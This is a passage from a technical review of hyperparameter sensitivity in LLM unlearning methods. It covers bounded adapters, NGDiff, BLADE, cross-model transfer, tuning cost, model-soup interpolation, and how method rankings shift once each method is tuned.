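It's also doubtful that the bound explains the tanh result. At the paper's learning rate of 5·10⁻⁵, 1,000 Adam updates can move an entry of A or B by at most about 0.05. With ordinary LoRA starting values and a rank of 4, an entry of AB would then stay below about 0.015. Tanh changes such a small value by less than 0.01%, so the tanh adapter should behave almost exactly like ordinary LoRA. Unless the starting values or scaling were unusual, the gap probably has another cause. Differences in settings are a plausible explanation, because Garg and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from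 other papers.

The sine version does change training, because sin(ω · AB) is close to ω · AB when AB is small. With ω = 100, the weights initially move about 100 times as far as with ordinary LoRA at the same learning rate. When Garg and colleagues swept ω, forget quality rose until about ω = 100 and then levelled off, while utility stayed flat. They take this as evidence that ω needs only coarse tuning. That seems fair above 100, but at lower values utility probably stayed flat because the model had changed little. They report results for one learning rate, and a different one might change the value of ω at which forget quality levels off.

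Garg and colleagues also varied the adapter rank from 4 to 32. In the results table for Llama-3.1-70B, forget quality ranges from 0.42 to 0.48 and utility is 0.69 or 0.70, so both change little across an eightfold increase in rank. However, the accompanying text gives forget qualities of 0.85 to 0.92 and utilities of 0.72 to 0.76 for what appear to be the same runs, so these figures need checking. They ran both sweeps themselves. The rank comparison includes other adapter methods, but those have no equivalent of ω.

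### Normalised gradients

A bounded loss still needs a retain weight. NGDiff, short for normalised gradient difference, removes it by dividing each gradient by its own length. If ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, the update is

θ ← θ − η_t · (∇ℓ_r / ‖∇ℓ_r‖ − ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖)

NGDiff also adapts the learning rate η_t during the run.

NGDiff's update has the same direction as gradient difference with γ = 1 and α reset at every step to ‖∇ℓ_f‖ / ‖∇ℓ_r‖. In the earlier example with two weights, where α had to lie between 1.5 and 3, NGDiff sets it to about 2.1. When the forget gradient doubles, the range becomes 3 to 6 and NGDiff's value rises to about 4.2. Whenever the forget and retain directions conflict, normalising sets α to the geometric mean of the two ends of the range.

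The guarantee holds only for exact gradients and small steps. At the start of a run, the retain gradient is close to zero and may be mostly noise from the choice of batch, but normalising still scales it to length 1. NGDiff also has no end point, because both gradients keep a length of 1 however much the model has forgotten. The outcome therefore still depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

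### BLADE's constraint

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, combines a forget loss that has an end point with a retain weight that adjusts itself. The forget loss asks the model to be uncertain. For a token with entropy H and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

max(0, τ · log V − H)

With the default τ = 0.7, a token stops contributing once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. For Llama-3.2, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this threshold equals the entropy of a choice among roughly 3,800 equally likely tokens.

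BLADE limits the retain loss to a budget ε, which it sets as a multiple of the average retain loss over a few initial training steps. Each round then works as follows:

1. Take three ordinary training steps on retain examples.
2. On a new retain batch, compute the excess r = L_retain − ε.
3. Take one Adam step on L_forget + α · r + (ρ/2) · max(0, r)².
4. If r is positive, add ρ · r to α. Otherwise, subtract 0.1 · ρ · |r|.

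(The paper writes λ for α, and ρ here is unrelated to Adaptive RMU.) The retain weight α rises ten times as fast as it falls. With the default ρ = 0.1, exceeding the budget by 0.5 in one round adds 0.05 to α, and undoing that takes ten rounds at 0.5 below the budget.

Tests on the Harry Potter books in MUSE suggest that both parts are necessary. BLADE's score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of retained knowledge and two measures of forgetting. The full method scored 0.823, compared with 0.233 when α and ρ were both zero. Keeping the constraint but using gradient ascent as the forget loss gave 0.160, so automatic balancing doesn't make up for a loss with no end point. Each figure comes from one seed, but these gaps are too large to be noise. Removing the three repair steps gave 0.819, so they hardly mattered on this benchmark.

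### BLADE's sweep

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues varied five settings one at a time, with eight values each, on three benchmarks, for 120 runs in total.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| multiplier for the budget ε | 0.85 or 3.2 | 0.75 to 3.2 |
| entropy target τ | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| rate at which α falls, relative to its rise | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1.0 |
| penalty ρ | 0.1 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| learning rate of the repair steps | 2·10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 2·10⁻³ |

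Varying any one setting changed the score by at most 0.045 on TOFU's forget01 split (for τ), 0.063 on the privacy half of KnowUnDo, a benchmark for private and copyrighted text (for the rate at which α falls), and 0.07 on the Harry Potter books (for the budget). On TOFU, three of the five settings changed the score by less than 0.01. Because the settings were varied over wide ranges, these results are the most thorough evidence of stability for any method in this section.

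According to the paper, ρ = 0.5 made utility collapse on the Harry Potter books. A collapse would lower the score by far more than 0.07, so the reported maximum seems to exclude that run.

The sweep also omitted the learning rate of the forgetting step, which is probably the setting most likely to cause trouble. The team set it separately for each benchmark, at 5·10⁻⁵ for TOFU and 3·10⁻⁵ for the others. BLADE corrects this rate once, early in the run, by a factor between 0.3 and 3. That may make the starting value less critical, but the sweep didn't test this.

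The budget also had to be set by hand, although the paper describes it as needing no manual calibration across benchmarks. On TOFU the multiplier is 0.85, which requires the retain loss to fall below its starting level. On MUSE and KnowUnDo it is 3.2, which lets the loss more than triple.

The 0.07 spread is larger than BLADE's lead over the next-best method on the Harry Potter books (0.065) and the privacy task (0.059), so a poor choice of one setting could erase the lead on either benchmark. The lead on forget01 was 0.118, well above the spread there. The baselines had no comparable sweep, and most ran with a single configuration on all the benchmarks, so the results can't show whether BLADE is less sensitive than the baselines.

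The score is a harmonic mean, so it may hide some variation on TOFU, where even the retain-only model had a utility of about 0.60. A run that keeps this utility and removes all the forget answers scores 0.82, so good settings cluster just below that limit. On forget01, BLADE scored 0.808 and the retain-only model 0.655. A setting that made BLADE match the retain-only model perfectly would therefore count as a drop of 0.15. Every run in the sweep scored well above 0.655, which means that BLADE reliably both removes the answers and over-unlearns.

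### Stability without forgetting

BLADE's stability at least does not come from leaving the model nearly unchanged. With utility at 0.60, it can score above 0.76 on forget01 only if the two measures of remaining knowledge average about 0.12 or less.

On the Harry Potter books, NPO inside BLADE's framework kept slightly more retained knowledge than the full BLADE method (0.662 compared with 0.658), and its retain loss would have looked stable. But it scored 0.997 out of 1 for word-for-word recall of the text it was meant to forget.

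SimNPO did much the same in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' TOFU runs on Llama-3.2-1B. Over three splits and five seeds, its mean utility stayed between 0.594 and 0.597, while gradient ascent's fell from 0.596 to zero as the forget set grew. But SimNPO still gave the forget answers a probability of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the retain-only model. The runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.7. On LPF, Singh and colleagues trained SimNPO for 60 epochs at twice that learning rate. The resulting model had lost most of the forget facts, but its win rate was only 0.12. The flat utility on TOFU was therefore a result of the settings, and is no reason to expect SimNPO to stay stable once it forgets enough.

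## Whether settings carry over to other models and data, and what tuning costs

If good settings carried over, a developer could tune a method once, on a small model and a benchmark that takes little compute, and reuse the settings on other models and data. The evidence suggests that old settings are a reasonable starting point for a new search but can't replace it. The direct test would be to run the same search on two models and score the best settings from each on the other model. The studies below come close to this, but mostly report only the settings or scores that each search ended with.

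### Another model

In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen models on TOFU's forget10 split with the same settings, and Qwen over-unlearned more. They judged this from maps of the test score around the trained weights, so they did not quantify the difference. A developer moving from Llama to Qwen would probably need a lower learning rate or a higher α.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tuned nine methods separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two open models that accept images as well as text. The models had to forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The table shows the learning rate chosen on each model for the eight methods that use one. An asterisk means the chosen rate was the highest tried on that model.

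| Method | LLaVA (× 10⁻⁵) | Qwen (× 10⁻⁵) | Same rates tried on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |
| gradient difference | 5* | 1* | no |
| gradient ascent with KL penalty | 5* | 2* | no |
| LLMU (ascent plus unrelated answers) | 5 | 2 | yes |
| NPO | 1 | 1* | no |
| refusal training | 20* | 20* | yes |
| SCRUB (moves away from the original predictions) | 10* | 10* | yes |
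| RMU | 5* | 5* | yes |

The chosen rate is the same on both models for four methods and differs by a factor of 2 to 5 for the other four. The rates may transfer fairly well, but the grids make it hard to tell. For refusal training, SCRUB and RMU, the chosen rate was the highest tried on both models, so their best rates may be higher and may differ between models. For the first three methods in the table, at least one of the chosen rates was never tried on the other model. LLMU is the only method whose best rate clearly differs between the two models.

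Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered forget-set accuracy on LLaVA but not on Qwen, possibly because the search on Qwen stopped at too low a learning rate. On LLaVA, the chosen rate of 5·10⁻⁵ reduced accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the forget set from 74.9% to 47.3%. On Qwen, the search stopped at 2·10⁻⁵, and accuracy was 88.8% both before and after unlearning. The method may instead be unsuited to Qwen.

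Refusal training nearly had the same problem. When Qwen was trained to forget fruits, learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5·10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ left accuracy almost unchanged after eight epochs, and only 2·10⁻⁴ worked. A grid that ended at 10⁻⁴ would have made the method look ineffective.

### Another dataset

Yang and colleagues illustrate the extra tuning that poor transfer requires with a search of up to seven runs, followed by six more after a change of model or dataset. The team used the same numbers as fixed limits in their experiments, so they are not estimates of how many runs a search needs. For NPO, seven runs can cover fewer than half of the 18 combinations of the three learning rates, two values of β and three loss weights that the paper lists. The team also treated the random seed as a setting, with four possible values.

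The six runs on WMDP and MUSE tested the best TOFU configuration and five new ones. Yang and colleagues write that this approach generally finds suitable settings faster than starting from scratch. That is plausible, but their main results don't include a search from scratch on these benchmarks for comparison.

The right learning rate can change a lot between datasets. Singh and colleagues ran JensUn at about 10⁻⁵ on less prominent facts, but on RWKU, rates of 2·10⁻⁶ and below were enough to remove most of the target knowledge. The two experiments also used different models, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

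*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) compared methods on TOFU and RWKU after tuning each by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next configuration. Each search started from the method's recommended settings. An AI judge graded the answers. Removal is the percentage fall in the judge's score on the forget set, measured with the same kind of worst-case test that Singh and colleagues used. Loss is the percentage fall in the average score on retained questions.

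| Method | TOFU removal | TOFU loss | RWKU removal | RWKU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 85.4 | 36.1 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 77.3 | 29.3 |

All eight methods that the paper tested on both benchmarks damaged retained knowledge more on RWKU, even after tuning. NPO removed almost the same amount on both benchmarks but did nearly eight times as much damage on RWKU, and SatImp showed the same pattern.

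A setting that is safe on TOFU may therefore be far too strong for knowledge about real people. The comparison is confounded by model size, since the TOFU tests used Llama-3.1-8B and the RWKU tests used the smaller Phi-3 Mini. RWKU also checks retention on facts closely related to the targets, which is a harder test. Each score comes from a single run, but gaps of 26 and 34 points are unlikely to be noise.

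### Fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge

One likely reason for poor transfer is that models learn TOFU's targets through fine-tuning but RWKU's through pretraining.

Chew and colleagues tested whether settings carry over between real and invented data. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones. They fine-tuned two models on the invented material, then ran NPO with identical settings on all four sets. On both models, performance on the invented material dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. Settings tuned on invented facts would therefore tend to remove too little when used on real ones, and too much in the reverse case.

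The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods. The paper attributes this to methods that either barely forgot anything or destroyed the model, which left little room for a difference.

This is good evidence for the two models tested, but only indirect evidence for text-only models. The curves measure answers to questions that come with an image, and a model can fail such a question because it no longer recognises the face, even if it retains the facts. NPO also lowered scores on text-only questions about the real concepts, by 34% on LLaVA and 46% on Qwen, but the paper gives no matching figures for the invented ones. All the fine-tuning and unlearning also used LoRA, and material learned through a small adapter may be unusually easy to remove with another one. I expect the direction of the effect to hold for text, but not necessarily its size.

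Slow fading also can't explain the low learning rates on RWKU, since on its own it would require higher ones. Damage to related knowledge is a better explanation. If real knowledge takes more training to remove and retained knowledge is damaged sooner, the working range narrows at both ends.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that removing pre-trained knowledge must have a cost. Suppose the score on the target has to fall by g, and moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most K. The weights then have to move by at least g/K. Suppose also that the score on other knowledge can improve by at most e per unit at first, but suffers a penalty of at least μ/2 times the squared distance. The loss of other knowledge is then

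loss ≥ (μ/2) · (g/K)² − e · g/K

This is positive if e is less than μg/(2K). When e is zero, doubling the required amount of forgetting quadruples the minimum loss.

Chew and colleagues point out that, for fine-tuned knowledge, reversing the fine-tuning removes the target without harming the original model's abilities. That holds only if the fine-tuning added nothing else worth keeping. In TOFU, fine-tuning also taught the model about the retained authors, so reversing it would erase that knowledge too. The argument for pre-trained knowledge is also conditional, because the squared penalty is based on the assumption that the target is entangled with other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

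### The size of the forget set

Settings may not carry over even between splits of the same benchmark. With the batch size of 32 and ten epochs that Yang and colleagues used on TOFU, training takes 20 updates on forget01, 70 on forget05 and 130 on forget10. If the learning rate is the same, its sum over all updates is therefore about 6.5 times as high on forget10 as on forget01.

Fixing the number of updates instead doesn't solve the problem. With 130 updates on each split, the model would train on every forget01 answer 65 times but on every forget10 answer only ten times. Changing the split therefore changes either the total movement of the weights or the number of passes over each answer.

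The earlier sweeps of α fit this, since NPO needed a higher α on very large forget sets and no single α suited gradient difference on all three standard splits. Retained data generally seems to need more protection when the forget set is larger, but these results don't give a formula for how much.

Very small forget sets can cause a different problem for methods that train an extra component during unlearning. Yüce and colleagues propose ATWU, which trains a small scorer to find the words in each answer that carry the fact. ATWU's advantage was smaller on the smallest TOFU splits, which they attribute to the scorer having too few training examples.

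Tuning on a smaller split reduces training time, by about 47% when Yang and colleagues moved from forget10 to forget05. But if the best α changes with the size of the forget set, the developer still has to check it on the full set.

### What a search costs

Training takes most of the tuning time. On Llama-3.2-1B and forget10, Yang and colleagues report that an NPO run takes 20.5 minutes, about twice as long as a gradient difference run. NPO is probably slower in part because it also needs predictions from the original model. A full evaluation takes 2.7 minutes for either method, and measuring extraction strength alone takes 0.05 minutes.

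The table shows what different searches cost at these prices, including one full evaluation of the final model. The last row is calculated for the 27 NPO configurations in the OpenUnlearning grid.

| Search | Training runs | Extraction-strength checks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| two runs plus interpolation | 2 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' tuning | 7 | 7 | 2.4 |
| full grid | 27 | 27 | 9.3 |

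On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's totals imply about 71 minutes per NPO run, so the full grid would take about 32 GPU-hours. That is manageable for one method on one dataset, but the total grows quickly with more methods and datasets. Even with six runs per benchmark, tuning NPO took 7.6 GPU-hours on WMDP, 13.0 on the Harry Potter books and 10.3 on the news articles.

GPU-hours also leave out the cost of AI judges. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once, citing the cost of computation and the judge model. Expensive evaluation can therefore reduce the number of repeat runs as well as configurations.

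### Interpolation instead of more runs

Yang and colleagues propose to replace most of the training runs with weighted averages of models that already exist. Their cheaper method, EfficientSoup, works as follows:

1. Train two unlearned models with the method's recommended settings and different random seeds.
2. Score both by the deviation described earlier, where lower is better.
3. Mix the weights of the original model and the better unlearned model. Try different proportions, narrowing the range as in a binary search, and keep the best mixture.
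4. Mix that model with the second unlearned model in the same way.
5. Run the full evaluation on the best model found at any step.

For example, suppose the best mixture in step 3 is 25% the original model and 75% the first unlearned model, and step 4 weights this mixture and the second unlearned model equally. The final weights are then 12.5% for the original model, 37.5% for the first unlearned model and 50% for the second.

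Like the calibration that Wang and colleagues used, mixing the original model back in can partly undo unlearning that went too far, but it can't complete unlearning that stopped too soon. Moderately strong settings are therefore safer than weak ones if a developer has to reuse old settings on a new model. But if the model has collapsed completely, mixing in enough of the original to repair it may also bring the target knowledge back.

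For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, EfficientSoup used 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 8.4, a 70% reduction. Nearly all of this comes from the choice to compare two training runs with seven, which is 71% less training. The reduction would be about a third compared with a three-run search and over 90% compared with the full grid, though the full grid might also produce a better model.

The quality of the result is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues score removal and retention out of 10 and combine them by taking the root mean square, so a model with 8 for removal and zero for retention would get 5.66. EfficientSoup raised NPO's combined score from 6.62 to 6.82 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.72 to 7.08 on Llama-3.2-1B. The original 1B model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 5.22, so the larger gain comes partly from a weak NPO baseline. Seven runs may not have been enough to tune NPO properly.

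An AI judge also scored replies to questions about the facts to be forgotten, based on whether they were fluent, relevant and accurate and left those facts out. On the 8B model, tuned NPO scored 1.0 out of 10 and EfficientSoup 1.6, so neither gave good replies, although the search took little compute.

EfficientSoup's gains on WMDP were modest. With NPO on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 28.6% to 27.4%, and MMLU accuracy, which was 58.5% before unlearning, rose from 50.1% to 51.2%. EfficientSoup used 2.8 GPU-hours and tuning used 7.6.

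A second method, PerformanceSoup, mixes the seven models from a finished search. It starts with the best one and adds the others in order of their scores, giving better models more weight and rejecting any addition that makes the mixture worse. For NPO on the 8B model, it raised the combined score from 6.62 to 6.93 and added 0.5% to the computation. Anyone who has run a search could reasonably try it.

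EfficientSoup has its own settings, but its results seem fairly insensitive to them. For gradient difference on Llama-3.2-3B, Yang and colleagues tried pairs of models that differed in seed, learning rate or loss weight, and the combined score stayed between 7.69 and 7.78. Search depth mattered more, with the score rising from 7.14 at a depth of two to 7.65 at three and 7.78 at four, and no further gain at five.

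The team that proposed the methods ran all of these tests, and on TOFU the search depends on extraction strength. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the deviation tracks their combined score closely. Some of that agreement follows from how the scores are defined, because extraction strength is part of both the removal and the retention score. Two other quick measures gave similar final scores for gradient difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Using the full evaluation at every step avoids the problem, but on Llama-3.2-1B it reduces the saving for NPO from 70% to 60%.

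Yüce and colleagues give independent reasons for caution about extraction strength. A model that repeats a whole answer but gets the last word wrong has an extraction strength of zero, the same as a model that knows nothing. They also compared methods on forget10 by the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets. FUNDIAL, which targets the nouns in each answer, scored 0.712 and ATWU scored 0.717, so a search based on this measure would rate them nearly equal. But when the AI judge graded the answers, removal minus loss was 35 points for FUNDIAL and 78 for ATWU.

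## How often rankings change when every method is tuned

Hyperparameter searches take a lot of compute, so many benchmarks run every unlearning method with the same settings. Chew and colleagues checked eight earlier benchmarks for models that accept images and found that five used one configuration for all methods, two chose settings for each method, and one did not list its settings. Where a paper did not explain its choice, they went by its released code. The number that used one configuration may be six, because their introduction cites PEBench as an example of shared settings, while their table lists it among the two that chose settings for each method.

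### A reversal between two learning rates

The clearest case of shared settings deciding a comparison comes from GEMMU, a benchmark by Chew and colleagues. They tested RMU and KL minimisation, which is gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained data, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The score was average performance on retained concepts minus average performance on forgotten ones, measured with new images and reworded questions. At a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU scored much higher than KL minimisation, which seemed to have no effect, but at 5·10⁻⁵ KL minimisation scored much higher than RMU.

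The order most likely changed because KL minimisation began to work at the higher learning rate, not because RMU broke down. The separate search for each method selected 5·10⁻⁵ over 10⁻⁵, so a benchmark that happened to use 5·10⁻⁵ for every method would have ranked this pair in the same order as the tuned comparison.

Even the tuned order depends on the type of question. GEMMU asks about each concept both with a picture and in text that names the concept. These scores for the tuned models come from averaging the paper's results separately for the two types:

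| Method | Picture questions | Text-only questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL minimisation | 15.6 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 37.2 | −1.4 | 17.9 |

After RMU, the model could no longer connect a photograph of a landmark it was meant to forget with what it knew about the landmark, but it could still answer most questions that named it. A benchmark with only picture questions would have favoured RMU by a wide margin, with the same learning rate and trained models.

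### Nine methods after separate searches

The full comparison covers nine methods on two models. Eight of the methods appeared earlier in the discussion of learning rates. The ninth, MANU, prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The ranks below are the published ones, and the scores are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Method | LLaVA score | LLaVA rank | Qwen score | Qwen rank |
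|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient difference | 60.9 | 1 | 53.6 | 2 |
| refusal training | 34.4 | 2 | 31.4 | 3 |
| KL minimisation | 34.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 7 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 4 | 59.0 | 1 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 5 | 31.3 | 4 |
| MANU | 4.2 | 6 | 21.6 | 5 |
| LLMU | 1.6 | 7 | 1.2 | 6 |
| gradient ascent | 0.0 | 8 | −0.6 | 8 |
| NPO | −0.1 | 9 | −1.2 | 9 |

KL minimisation drops from third to seventh, but its search on Qwen stopped at a learning rate that hardly changed the model. If KL minimisation is excluded, the last five methods come in the same order on both models, and only the order of the top three differs.

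Some of the ranks mean very little. A model that has lost everything scores 0, and the original models score −3.8 and −1.5, so the scores of LLMU, gradient ascent and NPO don't show selective forgetting. Refusal training and RMU are 0.06 points apart on Qwen, and Chew and colleagues used a single random seed.

The searches were also small. The team tried four configurations for most methods and six for NPO, SCRUB and RMU. For these three, it first tuned a method-specific hyperparameter at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then kept that value fixed while varying the learning rate. RMU's steering coefficient was therefore chosen at 10⁻⁵, although RMU's final learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The team did not tune the retain weight for any method.

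NPO may have come last because it ran without a retain loss. The paper's description of NPO doesn't mention one, and on Qwen the average score fell by 37 points on both forgotten and retained concepts. If NPO did run without one, no learning rate or β in the grid could have made it competitive with gradient difference, which had a retain loss.

Gradient difference also scores higher because it trains on the retained answers. On LLaVA, this raised accuracy on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions about retained concepts from 66% to 88%, which the score counts as better retention. If retained scores were capped at the original model's, gradient difference would still rank first on LLaVA, with 49.3, but refusal training would fall from second to fourth.

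Chew and colleagues point out that MANU did better than gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, which used shared settings. On GEMMU, gradient difference is far ahead on both models. Tuning may not be the cause of this reversal, because GEMMU also replaced invented people with real concepts and tested on new images.

### Equalising retention before comparing removal

If one method removes more and another retains more, we can't tell which is better, even after a perfect hyperparameter search. Wang and colleagues therefore bring every unlearned model to about the same level of retention and compare only how much of the forget set remains. They use the calibration described earlier, mixing the original weights back in until the model keeps about 90% of its original extraction strength on retained data (95% for Phi-1.5).

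A binary search finds the right mixture of the original and unlearned weights. It starts with equal parts, moves towards the unlearned weights if the mixture retains enough and towards the original weights if it doesn't, and halves the step each time.

They considered tuning the methods to reach the same retention instead, but found that the methods were too sensitive to their settings and that tuning would take too much compute. Mixing changes both scores smoothly, but it matches retention only approximately. The published algorithm returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture failed the test, and 7 of the 18 final Llama models fall below the target of 0.745.

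The table gives extraction strength on the forget set after mixing, for forget01, forget05 and forget10. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 0.133 / 0.703 / 0.492 | 0.375 / 0.296 / 0.249 |
| gradient difference | 0.029 / 0.339 / 0.098 | 0.345 / 0.414 / 0.494 |
| KL minimisation | 0.052 / 0.095 / 0.279 | 0.212 / 0.377 / 0.491 |
| refusal training | 0.239 / 0.550 / 0.740 | 0.600 / 0.452 / 0.550 |
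| NPO | 0.254 / 0.110 / 0.370 | 0.126 / 0.377 / 0.350 |
| RMU | 0.509 / 0.403 / 0.753 | 0.468 / 0.425 / 0.521 |

On Llama-2-7B, either gradient difference or KL minimisation has the lowest score on every split, ahead of NPO and RMU. On Phi-1.5, NPO has the lowest score on forget01, and plain gradient ascent has the lowest on the other two splits. Wang and colleagues discount those two results as over-unlearning because gradient ascent hardly lowered the scores on paraphrased questions (from 0.237 to 0.235 on forget05).

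This result supports their claim that the older methods remain competitive when tuned. Their sweeps of the retain weight α show how much of the ranking comes from tuning, which this result does not. The next table compares three rules for choosing α on Llama-2-7B. The middle rule uses their recommended values of 2 for gradient difference, 10 for KL minimisation and 20 for NPO. Bold marks the lowest score in each row.

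| Split | Choice of α | Gradient difference | KL minimisation | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 1 for all | **0.087** | 0.131 | 0.313 |
| forget01 | one value per method | **0.029** | 0.052 | 0.254 |
| forget01 | best for this split | 0.024 | **0.012** | 0.138 |
| forget05 | 1 for all | **0.436** | 0.690 | 0.606 |
| forget05 | one value per method | 0.339 | **0.095** | 0.110 |
| forget05 | best for this split | 0.090 | 0.095 | **0.044** |
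| forget10 | 1 for all | **0.293** | 0.425 | 0.614 |
| forget10 | one value per method | **0.098** | 0.279 | 0.370 |
| forget10 | best for this split | **0.098** | 0.279 | 0.321 |

On forget05, a different method wins under each rule, while on forget10 gradient difference wins under all three rules. With a shared α of 1, gradient difference is the best of the three methods on every split, but with tuning for each split, this holds only on forget10.

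Phi-1.5 behaves differently. With α = 1 for every method, NPO has the lowest score on the first split and KL minimisation has the lowest on the other two. Using one recommended value per method makes NPO the winner on the third split, but choosing the best α for each split makes KL minimisation the winner there again. Across both models, moving from α = 1 to the recommended values changes the winner in two of six cases. Moving from α = 1 to the best value for each split also changes the winner in two cases, but not the same two.

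Small differences in these tables are unreliable, because runs with identical settings can differ by about 0.1. Picking the best of eight values for each split also favours lucky runs. The changes on forget05 are still fairly convincing, since KL minimisation went from 0.690 to 0.095.

Wang and colleagues trained every method for five epochs at one learning rate per model, then varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for KL minimisation alone. Stopping after two epochs improved its score on forget05 from 0.095 to 0.023, with slightly better retention. NPO scored 0.110, but it might also have improved with the same extra search.

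### The same models in two different orders

Dorna and colleagues gave their methods more equal search budgets. They state that each method had 27 trials, but the grids they list contain 20 configurations for GradDiff and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for each of the other five methods. These gaps are too small to explain the large differences in the results.

One ranking of the tuned models uses the harmonic mean of their removal, utility and privacy scores. A second ranking omits privacy. The privacy score is based on four membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a text was in the training data. It is high when the unlearned model responds to these attacks as the retain-only model does.

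| Method | Removal | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
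| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Changing only whether privacy counts toward the ranking moves GradDiff from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6. Both rankings use the same eight trained models and the same component scores, so tuning does not cause the reversal.

A harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the smallest. A privacy score of 0.06 therefore limits AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO to a mean of 0.18, however well they remove the target information and retain the rest. SimNPO leads RMU by only about 0.005 before rounding, so the two are effectively tied.

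The search selected each model by removal and utility alone, but the first ranking scores the models on something the search did not use, so GradDiff's grid may have contained a milder configuration with a much better overall score.

SimNPO may even have benefited from a limited grid. The retain-only model scores 0.31 for removal, and the best SimNPO configuration scored 0.32. Because the selection rule favors further removal, a wider grid might have resulted in a SimNPO model with more removal that matched the retain-only model less closely and lost first place.

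### Comparing whole sweeps

Shkabrii and colleagues compare frontiers, which avoids picking one configuration for each method. Suppose method A keeps 95% of its utility at half the target level of forgetting and 60% at the full target, while method B keeps 85% and 80%. Two papers that each report one configuration per method could rank A and B in opposite orders, even if neither contained an error.

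All seven methods in the paper's comparison used the same models, data, optimiser and length of training. The hyperparameter searches covered the learning rate and any other settings that the original papers or OpenUnlearning had tuned. PINT, the paper's own method, led by about 0.05 in average area under the frontier.

The areas depend on how utility above the original model's is scored, which also matters for GEMMU. NPO and UNDIAL rose above the original model's utility on TOFU because they train on retain-set answers that are also in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues count anything above the original utility as 100%, which removes this advantage. That seems right if the aim is to measure damage, but it helps PINT, which trains only to keep its retained activations unchanged.

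PINT's largest lead was in a test with Gaussian poisons. An earlier experiment had added random noise to the model's input for some training sequences during pretraining. A statistical test can detect that noise in the model's gradients, and successful unlearning should make it undetectable. PINT achieved this while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best other method. Martin Pawelczyk, one of PINT's three authors, had also helped develop this test. An average lead of 0.05 over eight benchmarks adds up to 0.40, so one benchmark with a large gap could account for much of it.

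A second experiment gives stronger evidence for PINT's lead over RMU. The team trained a small Llama model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then had it forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep their majors. PINT and RMU both brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU but only to 97% with PINT, averaged over three seeds. The gap remained when the team tuned RMU's layers and other settings.

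A plausible reason why tuning didn't help is that RMU pushes all activations on forget text towards the same vector, which can erase the information about which person the question concerns. PINT only tries to make the activations uninformative about the next word. The experiment suits PINT's design, but a gap of 78 points is hard to attribute to poor settings.

In another test, the team matched the methods by how much they forgot instead of how much they retained. For each method, they chose the configuration closest to the retrained model on TOFU, then trained a simple classifier to predict the forgotten words from the unlearned model's internal activations. The classifier recovered the fewest words from PINT. Matching this way prevents a method from looking good simply because it over-unlearned, but it requires the retrained model.

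### How many leads survive

The table lists the main comparisons discussed so far in which at least one method had a hyperparameter search. "Unclear" means the comparison has no matching result from before tuning, or the tuning was too uneven to tell whether the ranking changed.

| Comparison | Methods | Tuning | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues, RMU and KL minimisation | 2 | two shared learning rates, then a search for each | yes, between the two rates |
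| Chew and colleagues, full ranking | 9 | 4 to 6 configurations each | unclear |
| Wang and colleagues, sweeps of α | 3 | 8 values each | winner changed in 2 of 6 cases |
| Dorna and colleagues | 8 | 20 to 27 configurations each | unclear |
| Shkabrii and colleagues, frontiers | 7 | about 43 configurations per benchmark, 9 on one | PINT led on average after tuning |
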